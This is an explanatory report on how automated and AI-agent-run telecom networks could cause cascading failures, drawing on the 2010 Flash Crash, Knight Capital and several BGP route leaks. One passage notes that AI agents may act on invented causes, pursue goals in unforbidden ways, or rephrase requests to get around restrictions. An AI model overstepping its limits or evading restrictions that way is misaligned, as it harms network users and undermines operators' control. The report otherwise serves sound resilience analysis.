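# How self-optimizing, AI-run networks could cause cascading infrastructure failure

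## How automated networks work and how failures spread

An autonomous network is a telecommunications or computer network run largely by software. The software measures traffic and faults, decides on a change, applies it and measures again, with no person in between. Engineers call this cycle a closed control loop. Telecom operators have worked on such automation for years, and AI agents are now starting to take over some tasks that used to need an engineer. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as changing a router's settings.

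Payments, emergency calls, railways and hospitals depend on these networks. When people make changes by hand, a mistake spreads about as fast as they can type, and a colleague may notice it. A closed control loop removes that delay, so it can repair a fault before any customer notices, but it can also repeat a wrong action hundreds of times before anyone has read the first alarm. How could a small fault in such a network become a failure of many services, and do AI agents make that more likely? Most of the documented failures involved ordinary software and no AI, so each one needs a separate argument for how far it applies to AI-run networks.

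### The control plane and BGP

*Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a network's control plane, which decides where traffic goes, from its forwarding plane, which carries it. The control plane works out paths and writes them into tables in the routers, the machines that pass each packet along. If a digger cuts a cable, the control plane finds another path. But if the control plane itself goes wrong, traffic can fail to arrive even when every cable and router is in good order.

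Most internet routers have traditionally run their own control plane, the software that decides where traffic goes. Software-defined networking, as Haleplidis and colleagues describe it, moves those decisions into separate software that can reprogram many machines through a common interface. An operator can then control a whole network from one place, but a mistake made there can also affect the whole network.

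The internet has no central controller and consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Engineers call each one an "autonomous system" because it sets its own routing policy, not because it is automated. These networks find one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbors add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, until distant routers know which way to send traffic for those addresses.

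Routers choose among competing announcements by simple rules, and the strongest is to prefer the most specific one. If one network announces a block of 256 addresses and another announces half of that block, traffic for those 128 addresses goes to the second network wherever routers accept its announcement, even if the first network is the rightful holder.

*Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (Sriram and Montgomery, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that BGP's original design could not check whether a network had the right to make an announcement. Networks can now add such checks, but without them a false announcement spreads just as a true one does. One common accident is the route leak, in which an announcement spreads further than it should. Typically, a small network that buys service from two large providers passes routes it learned from one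 on to the other. The small network then becomes a path between the two providers and may drop much of the extra traffic. A leak in March 2012 involving the Australian providers Dodo and Telstra caused a nationwide internet outage.

### A closed control loop in a mobile network

3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, divides a closed control loop into four steps: monitoring, analysis, decision and execution. Its *Pseudo-CR on Rapporteur cleanup and corrections* (2025), an amendment to a draft standard, defines the loop as running without human intervention, except possibly when someone first configures it.

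A cell tower that sheds users to a less busy neighbor is a good example. (Strictly, a tower often serves several areas, called cells, and the loop works on cells.) A phone normally changes cells when the neighbor's signal has beaten the current one by a set margin for a set time. The operator can therefore move the border between two cells without touching an antenna, simply by changing the margin. Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues, in *Coordinating Handover Parameter Optimization and Load Balancing in LTE Self-Optimizing Networks*, simulated a loop that does this once a second:

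1. Monitoring: the software collects the load on each cell and the signal strengths that phones report.
2. Analysis: it divides the capacity that all active users need by the capacity the cell has. The result can exceed 100 percent, which means that some users are getting less than the promised data rate.
3. Decision: it picks a less loaded neighbor and a new margin for that pair of cells.
4. Execution: it applies the margin and hands over the phones that now fall on the neighbor's side. Because the border has moved, they do not bounce straight back. A second later the loop starts again.

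The simulation sent a crowd of 50 users through a network that already had 14 users in every cell. Over 20 minutes, load balancing cut the average number of users with too little capacity from 8.2 to 1.8. But it also raised the radio link failure ratio, which compares lost radio connections with active calls, from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, probably because a phone switched early to another cell has a weaker signal and more interference from the cell it just left. The load balancer was a fixed algorithm with no AI, and it worked as designed, but its formula did not include radio link failures.

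The same gap can also be geographic. 3GPP distinguishes the area a loop measures, the area it may change and the area its changes affect. In the draft's example, a loop acts in cell A and its designers expect effects in cells A to D. If the change also disturbs cells E and F, the loop's own data does not account for the disturbance. If another loop is running in those cells, it may respond, and AI controllers in mobile networks can end up working against one another in this way.

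### Levels of autonomy

TM Forum, an industry association of telecom operators and their suppliers, grades networks from level 0 to level 5. In the table below, the level names follow TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), and the repair times come from its *Autonomous Networks* (2019). The examples adapt use cases from the 2019 paper to the current definitions.

| Level | Name | Example | Time to repair a service |
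|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | An engineer restores a base station by hand after a power failure | Weeks |
| 1 | Assisted operation | A timer switches a base station off at a set hour each night | Days |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Software restarts the base station after a power failure, by a fixed rule | Hours |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The radio network powers transmitters up and down as traffic changes, under policies that engineers can adjust | Minutes |
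| 4 | High autonomy | Software predicts a fiber fault and reroutes mobile and fixed traffic before customers notice | Seconds |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Software sets up and maintains a company's private connection across several operators' networks | "Services never fail" |

The last entry is an aspiration. The scheme is more useful for showing which tasks fall to people and which to the system. Assessors look at five tasks: awareness of what is happening, analysis, decision, execution, and the intent that sets the goal. People make the decisions up to level 2, share them with the system at level 3, and leave them to the system at level 4. A closed control loop may already run at level 2, but it only carries out decisions that people wrote down in advance.

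Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* points out that a level 4 network still has an operations team, and people still help to set the network's goals. Assessors grade one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault repair in the radio network, rather than the whole company, so an operator can be at level 4 there and at level 2 elsewhere. More than a dozen operators have pledged to reach level 4 in several parts of their networks between 2025 and 2027. For fault repair, TM Forum's target is to handle at least 90 percent of the listed situations automatically, with a person reviewing certain repairs.

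### Scripts, trained controllers and AI agents

A network's autonomy level shows how much its software does alone. TM Forum says AI becomes necessary at level 4. At least below that, the level is a poor guide to what kind of software the network uses, and the kind of software matters a good deal for working out how the network might fail.

A fixed script follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as shifting a cell's border by one decibel if its load stays above 90 percent for five minutes. It typically fails when a situation arises that the engineer did not foresee and following the rule produces a bad result. Every copy of the script will fail in the same way under the same conditions, and an engineer who finds the faulty line can correct it.

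A trained controller learns its behavior from data. Developers might train one on a year of traffic so that it moves users off a cell before it fills up. It can learn patterns that nobody would think to write into a rule, but its output may be badly wrong in conditions that were rare or absent in the data, such as a stadium evacuation. The output may give no sign that the situation is unfamiliar, and engineers will not find a single faulty line of code afterwards. If the controller keeps learning while in service, earlier test results may also no longer apply.

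An AI agent built on a language model can take a much wider range of actions. It can read alarms, maintenance tickets and manuals, form a plan and then use whatever tools it has access to. It can also fail in more ways. It may act on a cause it has invented, misread an instruction or pursue its goal in a way nobody thought to forbid. Ericsson, which sells such systems, acknowledges in its white paper *Networks that reason and act* that generative AI is non-deterministic (the same input can produce different outputs) and prone to hallucination (producing false statements). The paper also warns that restrictions must hold when an agent rephrases a request to get around them. A successful trial of an agent is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than a successful trial of a script. According to the *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026) from GSMA, the mobile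 industry association, general-purpose agents fall short in telecom networks on reliability, real-time operation and coordination at scale.

Some network decisions must happen within milliseconds, which limits where agents can be used. Ericsson would leave strict real-time work to dedicated systems and put agents in a layer above them. An agent might tell the load balancer to save energy, for example, and the load balancer would move the phones. The agent's mistake would develop slowly, but the control loops below it would carry it out at full speed. Operators can restrict this in advance. ETSI, the European telecom standards body, describes policies that set the conditions under which a loop may act on its own.

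### Three routes to a wide failure

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input. For example, if a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, it picks up a faint noise, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks that up as well, until a howl fills the room within a second or two. Something similar happens in a computer network when a server fails and its work moves to other servers and overloads them. A cascading failure occurs when each part that fails this way overloads or disables others.

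A synchronized policy error is a wrong rule or setting applied to many systems at nearly the same time. It is like the head office of a restaurant chain sending out a soup recipe with ten times too much salt. Every branch serves bad soup that evening because every kitchen is in working order and follows the recipe. The fault does not spread from one kitchen to another.

A common-mode fault is one defect or dependency that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. For example, if two electric alarm clocks are plugged into the same socket, the second protects against the first one breaking but not against a blown fuse. This kind of weakness may go unnoticed for years, whereas a synchronized policy error begins when a person or program makes a change. AI agents from different companies could share a common-mode fault if they all use the same supplier's model.

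Common-mode faults make things fail together more often than chance would predict. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, studied 14 years of power-line outages at a North American utility. They found that 8.4 percent of outage episodes began with two lines failing at practically the same moment, compared with at most 0.2 percent if lines failed independently. More than half of those pairs were lines that met at one end. One likely cause is substation equipment that disconnects two lines in response to a single fault.

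The three routes often combine. A wrong setting can shut down half the servers in a data center, and the other half can then fail through feedback as they take on the extra work. The routes still need different remedies, because applying changes to a few systems first limits the damage from a synchronized policy error but doesn't help when systems share a dependency, such as two clocks plugged into the same socket.

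### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose that each round of a feedback loop returns a fraction *g* of the disturbance that went into it. The first round adds *g* times the original, the second adds *g* times that, and so on. For any *g* below 1 the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

times the original disturbance. At *g* = 0.5 it is twice the original, and at *g* = 0.9 it is ten times. At *g* = 1 every round adds as much as the one before and the sum grows without limit; above 1 the rounds themselves get bigger. Real growth stops somewhere, usually because nothing is left to overload.

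The formula's total rises steeply as *g* approaches 1. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. A network can therefore absorb small faults for years, then suffer a large failure from one after a modest rise in load. During an incident, *g* also rises, because each failure uses up spare capacity and makes the next more likely. If *g* reaches 1, the overload may continue after its original cause has gone, which engineers call metastable failure.

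Dobson and colleagues grouped power line outages into successive generations and found that each outage was followed by an average of 0.28 more in the next generation, which gives a total of about 1.4 times the initial outages. The average was 0.55 in episodes that involved bad weather, which gives a total of about 2.2 times, and 0.13 in the others. The weather figure probably overstates how much outages cause one another, since a storm also knocks out lines that have no influence on each other. The method could be applied to a telecom network, but the numbers do not transfer because they come from power lines with no AI involved.

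In a simple model of this kind, a value below 1 means that the chain eventually dies out, as *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) explains. The chain may still cause many outages before it stops. In the data from Dobson and colleagues, 84 percent of episodes did not spread beyond the initial outages, but 0.7 percent reached ten outages or more.

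Unlike the feedback described so far, which adds to a disturbance, a control loop is supposed to reduce it. Whether it does depends on timing. *Stability*, a textbook chapter on feedback from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that corrections take time to show up in the measurements. A loop that reacts strongly in the meantime will overcorrect, and if the overcorrection is larger than the original error, the next one will be even larger.

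Suppose a cell is 20 users over its target, and a control loop acts once a second on measurements that are two seconds old. The loop moves 20 users away, which is the right number. But the next two measurements date from before the move, so it moves 20 more each time, leaving the cell 40 users under its target. The loop then starts pulling users back, again using old measurements, and a few seconds later the cell is 80 over. The swings keep growing until the loop runs out of users to move or reaches a limit on its settings.

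Fresher data or smaller corrections would fix this. If the same loop moved only a quarter of the measured excess each time, it would overshoot by about three users and then settle. It would also take longer to relieve the cell, so designers have a reason to prefer larger corrections.

### Local faults, large outages and failures across sectors

A local fault affects one component, one site or a small area, and backup equipment may hide it completely. In a large outage, one operator's or provider's service fails for many customers or over a wide area. In a failure across sectors, the outage stops organizations in other sectors from working, so trains stand still, shops cannot take cards, or emergency calls do not connect. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* describes all three stages for electricity. The loss of a few components sets off a widespread blackout, which then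 causes failures in transport, communications and water supply.

The word "cascading" is used in two ways. Power engineers generally use it for failures that spread within the grid. Others use it for one infrastructure bringing down another, a usage that IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) traces to the researcher Peerenboom. In this second sense, two sectors knocked out by the same storm have a common cause and are not a cascade, because neither brought down the other. Calling an event a cascade across sectors therefore requires evidence that the network outage stopped the other service.

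The number of customers affected also does not determine whether a failure has spread to another sector. A fault that cuts off a single emergency call center has already done so, though it may affect far fewer lines than a nationwide loss of home broadband.

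## The 2010 Flash Crash: trading programs reacting to one another

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes and recovered most of that loss within about 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. The Flash Crash, as traders call it, is one of the best-documented cases of automatic programs from different firms causing trouble by reacting to one another while each followed its own instructions. None of them was an AI agent. The central program followed one fixed rule, and outside analysts have never seen the code of most of the others.

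The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of who traded what.

### Minute by minute

The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Selling E-Minis is a quick way to protect a portfolio against a fall in the whole market. All E-Minis trade on a single exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago, whereas shares trade on many exchanges.

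Investors were already worried that Greece would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 2.5 percent, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020) by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to target sales equal to 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes on May 6. Earlier that year, the company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts using methods that also took price and time into account.

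High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use fast programs to buy and resell within seconds or minutes, and they avoid holding much at once. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Few other buyers remained, so the firms' programs increasingly traded the same contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

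By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

Individual shares were hit harder. Some traders had been buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares, or funds that hold them, to profit from the gap in price. This moved selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market, where falling prices set off stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a share drops to a chosen price. Meanwhile, many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some of those firms stayed out while people checked what was happening.

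When no serious buyers remain, a sell order executes at whatever bid is left. Some trading firms kept placeholder bids of one cent to meet a duty to quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

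### How the selling could speed itself up

Suppose that traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute before a selling program starts, and that each minute the program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. It sells 900 contracts in its first minute. If the buyers keep those contracts, the total volume rises to 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute and soon settles at 989 a minute.

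Now suppose trading firms pass the contracts along, so that each one changes hands ten times within the minute. The 900 sales now add 9,000 to the volume instead of 900. The program sells 1,710 contracts in the second minute, which adds 17,100 to the normal 10,000, so it sells 2,439 in the third.

| | Each contract changes hands once | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
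| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,710 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,439 |
| Minute 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 3,095 |
| Minute 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 3,686 |
| Eventual rate | 989 | 1,636 | 9,000 |

In this case, *g* in the earlier feedback formula is 0.09 times the number of times each contract changes hands, so it is 0.9 in the last column. If each contract changed hands twelve times, *g* would exceed 1 and the selling would accelerate until the program had nothing left to sell. The designers presumably tied the selling to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more, but a contract that goes back and forth between two trading firms adds to the volume without adding a buyer.

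The real numbers fit such a loop but do not prove it. Kirilenko and colleagues counted about 2.4 million contracts traded in an average 405-minute session over the three days before the crash, or some 5,900 a minute. At that trading rate, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to finish, rather than the twenty minutes it took. Feedback can explain only part of the difference, because bad news from Europe had also made the market busier.

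### What the account records revealed

Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's records of every completed E-Mini trade, including which account was on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held. They classified sixteen accounts that bought and sold constantly while holding little as high-frequency traders, and slower accounts with the same habits as market makers.

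The high-frequency traders behaved on May 6 much as they had on the three days before. The second-by-second relationship between prices and the contracts they held did not change when prices collapsed, although it did for market makers. Their share of trading fell from 34 to 29 percent, but the high-frequency traders traded more in total because market volume more than doubled.

The group had never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, or 6,000 together with the market makers. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell roughly 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. The usual middlemen could not have absorbed that many even if they had all kept trading normally. Traders who were selling shares at the same time bought much of the excess, and their share sales spread the pressure to the stock market.

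No program had to malfunction for this to happen. A firm is prudent to limit its holdings to 4,000 contracts, and on most days someone else buys what it sells. On May 6, many firms were near their limits at once. The high-frequency traders also tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, whereas market makers tended to do the opposite at the moment of the price change. Prices fell considerably further when the high-frequency group sold its 2,000 contracts, but trading and prices influence each other, and the study's statistics cannot separate cause from effect.

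### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staffs blamed the selling program combined with an already unsettled market. CME Group (2010) objected the day after the report appeared, pointing out that the seller had accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

The 5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that works from the previous minute's volume will always fall behind when volume is rising fast. In the second minute of the last column above, for example, it sells only 6 percent of the current volume while the loop is gathering speed. The other objection is harder to answer. The program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and 40,000 afterwards, and the later sales did not stop the recovery. Its selling can therefore have caused a crash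 only because buyers were scarce when it started. (CME Group also had a reputation to protect, since the trouble had started in its market.)

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Five years later, CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao had used a program to place four to six very large sell orders just above the market price and move them whenever the price moved, so that they stayed visible but rarely traded. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders expect heavy selling. The agency alleged that he had kept it up for more than two hours before the crash, with orders worth close to $200 million.

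Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same short title, tested that claim using data on both completed trades and orders waiting in the market. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up at some distance from the current price, as the charge implied. But on the days they sampled, such orders had almost no effect on later prices, and they judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They accepted that some firm's program might have been set to detect exactly that pattern, and that nobody could rule out an effect if so.

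Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to CFTC (2016), he also admitted in a related settlement that he had successfully manipulated the E-Mini price on at least 12 days, including May 6. His admission is good evidence of manipulation, but it does not establish that the manipulation was necessary for the crash.

The selling program is the better-supported explanation. Aldrich and colleagues found the regulators' explanation consistent with their data, and they could reproduce a crash of this kind in a simulation. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues is a less independent check, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of it. Its data also excluded orders that never traded, so it could not have included most of Sarao's orders. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of the participants to see whether the crash would still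 have happened, and an investigator of a failure among several companies' network programs might face the same problem.

### Knight Capital and the Treasury market

A trading program can also do great damage without any other program reacting to it. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. Its order-routing software turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

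Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers and no colleague checked. Knight had earlier moved the function that stopped the old code once a customer's order was complete, and had never retested the old code after the move. The server therefore kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

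Knight lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reported that the firm had also ignored dozens of error messages before the trading began. The incident came from a bug in ordinary software, and Knight could have ended it by switching the software off. No single firm could have stopped the Flash Crash that way, and none had a bug in its code to find.

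A sharp market swing can happen without a single trigger. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of October 15, 2014, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, an extraordinary movement for one of the world's largest markets. Automated trading firms handled much of the volume, but investigators found neither a broken program nor one dominant order.

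### Circuit breakers

A market circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The five-second pause in the E-Mini was a small one, triggered by a mechanism called Stop Logic. It acts when a chain of stop orders, each setting off the next, would push the price outside a fixed band, which for the E-Mini was six index points either way. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades happen. An auction then sets a new starting price. Five seconds is too short for most people to do anything useful, but programs can refill an empty list of buy orders in that time. The pause also interrupts the loop, because without trades there is no new volume.

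Most accounts credit the pause with ending the fall, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. They suggest, as a preliminary idea, that traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The pause may have allowed the data to catch up.

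After the crash, regulators introduced a rule that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent within five minutes. By 2015 a system of moving price bands had replaced that rule. A separate market-wide circuit breaker stopped all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7 percent below the previous day's close.

The new system faced a hard test on August 24, 2015, when US markets opened after a steep fall in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds were hit especially hard. Such a fund trades like a share but holds a basket of other shares, and trading firms keep its price in line by comparing it with the basket. They could not do this reliably when some of the shares in the basket had not opened and others were paused, so many firms quoted poor prices or withdrew. Some funds then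 fell far more than the shares they held, which led to more pauses and left even less information for pricing everything else. The exchanges also lacked a uniform approach to such conditions, as the law firm Katten noted in its summary of the SEC staff's study of that day.

The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, even though six of 41 very large companies had fallen more than 20 percent below their previous close soon after opening. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces findings from the SEC study, gives a likely reason: the index used the previous day's closing price for shares that had not yet opened. It therefore probably showed a smaller fall than live prices did, and that fall never reached the 7 percent threshold. Old measurements can make a control loop overcorrect, and they can also keep a safeguard from acting, as may have happened here.

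A circuit breaker can also change how traders behave before it halts trading. In a study of a sharp fall in October 1997, the SEC listed fear that the market might close early among the factors that may have made prices fall faster. Breakers can still be useful. In March 2020, the market-wide breaker halted trading on four days as the pandemic spread, and SIFMA found that markets kept functioning. But that crisis was slower than the Flash Crash and had a cause outside the market, and the breaker halted all shares together.

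### What carries over to networks

Network software can get caught in the same kind of loop if it acts on a number that its own actions change. Suppose a program adds capacity to a service whenever requests increase. If the service is failing and customers' devices keep retrying, the program will count the retries as demand, just as the selling program counted reselling as volume. Several companies' programs can also reach their separate limits at the same time. Testing each program alone would reveal neither problem. The Flash Crash arose from interactions between programs that were working as designed. AI agents could cause such failures without sharing a model or communicating, as long as each reacts to conditions that the others affect. The trading evidence cannot show how likely that is, since it comes from much simpler and faster programs that had few actions to choose from.

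Markets also have a way of recovering that networks lack. When a share price falls far too low, traders have a reason to buy, which pushes the price back up. An overloaded router does not attract spare capacity in the same way, and when it drops traffic, the retries may add to its load.

Exchanges could pause E-Mini trading for five seconds with little disruption and cancel the worst share trades afterwards. A telecom operator that stops traffic causes the outage it was trying to prevent. It can instead stop its software from making further changes while calls continue, but a freeze that comes too late may lock in a bad setting. The operator also can't undo a failed emergency call after the network recovers.

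## The 2019 route leak: a traffic optimizer that misdirected the internet

On June 24, 2019, a metals company in Pennsylvania became the preferred route to about 20,000 blocks of internet addresses, including some of Amazon's, Facebook's and Apple's. The company, Allegheny Technologies, could not carry the traffic, and many websites were unreachable from large parts of the internet for about two hours. The false routes came from a route optimizer, a program that a regional internet provider used to improve its own traffic. The optimizer was conventional software with no AI, and both it and the routers that followed its routes worked as designed.

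### How the routes escaped

BGP chooses routes without measuring how fast they are. A route optimizer looks for faster or cheaper paths and adjusts the routing in real time, so it is a closed control loop. DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, used one made by Noction. According to Noction's *Incident response*, the program can split a block of addresses into smaller blocks and leave the original route in place. Routers prefer routes to smaller blocks, so the optimizer's routes override the original.

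DQE needed the smaller blocks only inside its own network, but it also sent them to its customer Allegheny. Allegheny also bought service from Verizon and passed the routes on to it, and Verizon announced them to the rest of the internet. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other firms' sites, lost about 15 percent of its global traffic at the worst point, according to its postmortem, *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*.

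Independent data support this account. In a message to a network operators' mailing list that same day, Toonk (2019) counted about 2,400 affected networks and dated the leak from 10:34 to 12:37 UTC. For *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, Levy (2019) searched a public archive of routing data and found at least 101 leaked Cloudflare routes, with almost the same start and end times. Levy worked for Cloudflare but published the commands so that anyone could repeat the search.

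The leak started at 6:34 a.m. US Eastern time, and Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching anyone at DQE or Verizon. They eventually reached someone at DQE who could stop the announcements to Allegheny, and the internet stabilized. Verizon had not replied more than eight hours after the incident. Traffic using IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, was unaffected only because Allegheny had never enabled IPv6.

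### Why routers chose the smaller blocks

An address of the older kind, IPv4, consists of 32 bits, which people write as four numbers from 0 to 255. In 104.20.0.0/20, one of Cloudflare's blocks, the number after the slash means that all addresses in the block share their first 20 bits. The other 12 bits can vary, so the block holds 2¹² = 4,096 addresses. Fixing one more bit cuts it in half, and the optimizer did exactly that:

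| Block | Addresses | Range | Where the route led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104.20.0.0/20 | 4,096 | 104.20.0.0 to 104.20.15.255 | To Cloudflare by the normal path |
| 104.20.0.0/21 | 2,048 | 104.20.0.0 to 104.20.7.255 | Through Verizon, Allegheny and DQE |
| 104.20.8.0/21 | 2,048 | 104.20.8.0 to 104.20.15.255 | Through Verizon, Allegheny and DQE |

Suppose a phone requests a page from 104.20.9.1. A router on the way finds two matching entries in its table, the /20 and the second /21. It follows the /21 because that entry matches more bits of the address, a rule called longest prefix match. The router would make the same choice even if the /20 led to a fast link nearby, since BGP compares the quality of two paths only when both lead to exactly the same block. The two /21s together covered all 4,096 addresses in the /20, so Cloudflare's own route stayed in the tables but carried no traffic wherever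 both had arrived.

The rule is useful in normal operation. A provider can announce one large block of addresses for all its customers, and a customer that also connects through a second provider can announce its own small part of that block as an exception.

### The missing safeguards

Noction acknowledged that filtering had been inadequate at all three networks. A route filter is a rule for which routes a network sends to a neighbor or accepts from one. At least five safeguards could have stopped some or all of the leak:

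| Network | Missing safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| DQE | A filter or "no export" tag on the optimizer's routes | The routes never reach Verizon |
| Allegheny | A filter that lets out only Allegheny's own addresses | Verizon receives very few routes |
| Verizon | A limit on how many routes the customer may send | Verizon's router closes the connection |
| Verizon | A filter based on public routing registries | Verizon rejects the leaked routes |
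| Verizon | Route origin validation | Verizon rejects those that conflict with a signed record |

Nobody has established why Allegheny's router passed the routes on. On the day of the leak, network engineer Job Snijders (2019) suspected that Allegheny had just opened a new connection to Verizon without setting a filter. Under the RFC 8212 standard, a router announces nothing to a neighbor until someone has set a policy, but older routers may announce everything without one.

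The evidence on Verizon is firmer. Levy found only one address block registered to Allegheny, so even a limit of several hundred routes would have closed Verizon's connection to Allegheny almost at once, and Allegheny would have kept its link through DQE. The registries also listed the networks that DQE expected to announce for its customers. Cloudflare was not on that list, and Levy concluded that Verizon had not used it.

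Origin validation relies on signed records in which the holder of an address block states which network may announce it as its own and the longest prefix that others should accept. Cloudflare's records allowed nothing longer than /20. The leaked paths still ended in Cloudflare's network number, so the origin matched, and the leaked /21s were invalid only because they were too long. Validation would have let through leaked routes whose owners had published no record, or one that allowed the longer prefixes.

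The experience of other large networks is good evidence that a single filter could have been enough. The biggest providers all connect to one another directly, so one of them has no reason to reach another through a third network. AT&T, NTT and Telia rejected any route they received from one of these providers if another appeared further along the path. AT&T also used origin validation, and its traffic that day looked normal. Cogent, Sprint and Telecom Italia accepted the leaked routes.

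### Two earlier accidents

On April 25, 1997, a router at the US provider MAI received about 23,000 routes from a customer and split them into more than 73,000 smaller blocks. It also deleted the record of each path, so the routes appeared to begin at MAI. Engineers still call the incident AS7007, after MAI's network number. In *7007 Explanation and Apology*, Bono (1997) admitted that MAI had failed to filter the customer's routes but could not explain the splitting. Freedman (1997), who worked for another affected provider, reported in *7007* that MAI suspected a bug in the router. After 45 minutes MAI unplugged all its equipment, but Sprint's network kept spreading the router's routes, and some remained elsewhere until the evening.

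Pakistan Telecom diverted YouTube's traffic on February 24, 2008, while trying to block the site within Pakistan. It announced a /24 block of 256 addresses inside YouTube's /22, and its provider PCCW passed the announcement on worldwide. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by the internet registry for Europe and the Middle East, found that the route had finished spreading within two minutes. YouTube responded after 80 minutes with its own /24, and soon afterwards split that block into two /25s. Routers prefer the smaller block, so the /25s should have replaced the false route everywhere, but they reached only 21 of the networks that supplied RIPE NCC with data, compared with 105 for the /24. PCCW withdrew the false route after a little over two hours.

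The false routes of 1997 came from a rare malfunction, and in 2008 people created one deliberately to block a single site. An optimizer that splits address blocks creates such routes all the time, for thousands of addresses that belong to other companies, and a filter has to keep every one of them inside the network. The human error in 2019 was ordinary carelessness with filters. Allegheny could have leaked normal routes through the same mistake, but those routes would have had to compete with equally specific ones.

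### The argument over route optimizers

In its defense, Noction said that many networks use more specific routes to steer traffic, with or without an optimizer, and that filters exist to contain them. It counted almost 2,300 leaks and hijacks in the previous seven months and said its product had played a part in one. Hammett (2019), a US network operator, argued similarly on the operators' mailing list that optimizers harm the wider internet only when filters fail, and that failed filters more often let through other mistakes.

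Two years before the leak, Snijders (2017) warned in *BGP Optimizers* that operators cannot expect invented routes to stay inside a network forever, because router software has bugs and people make configuration mistakes. In reply to Hammett, Snijders (2019) distinguished an ordinary leak from an optimizer leak. An ordinary leak spreads real routes, which are often longer than the normal ones, so many networks ignore them. Networks that use them can still deliver traffic, perhaps slowly. An optimizer leak spreads invented routes, and Snijders said that packets following them loop and never arrive. Toonk and Cloudflare blamed congestion for the June 24 outages, so loops may have mattered less that day.

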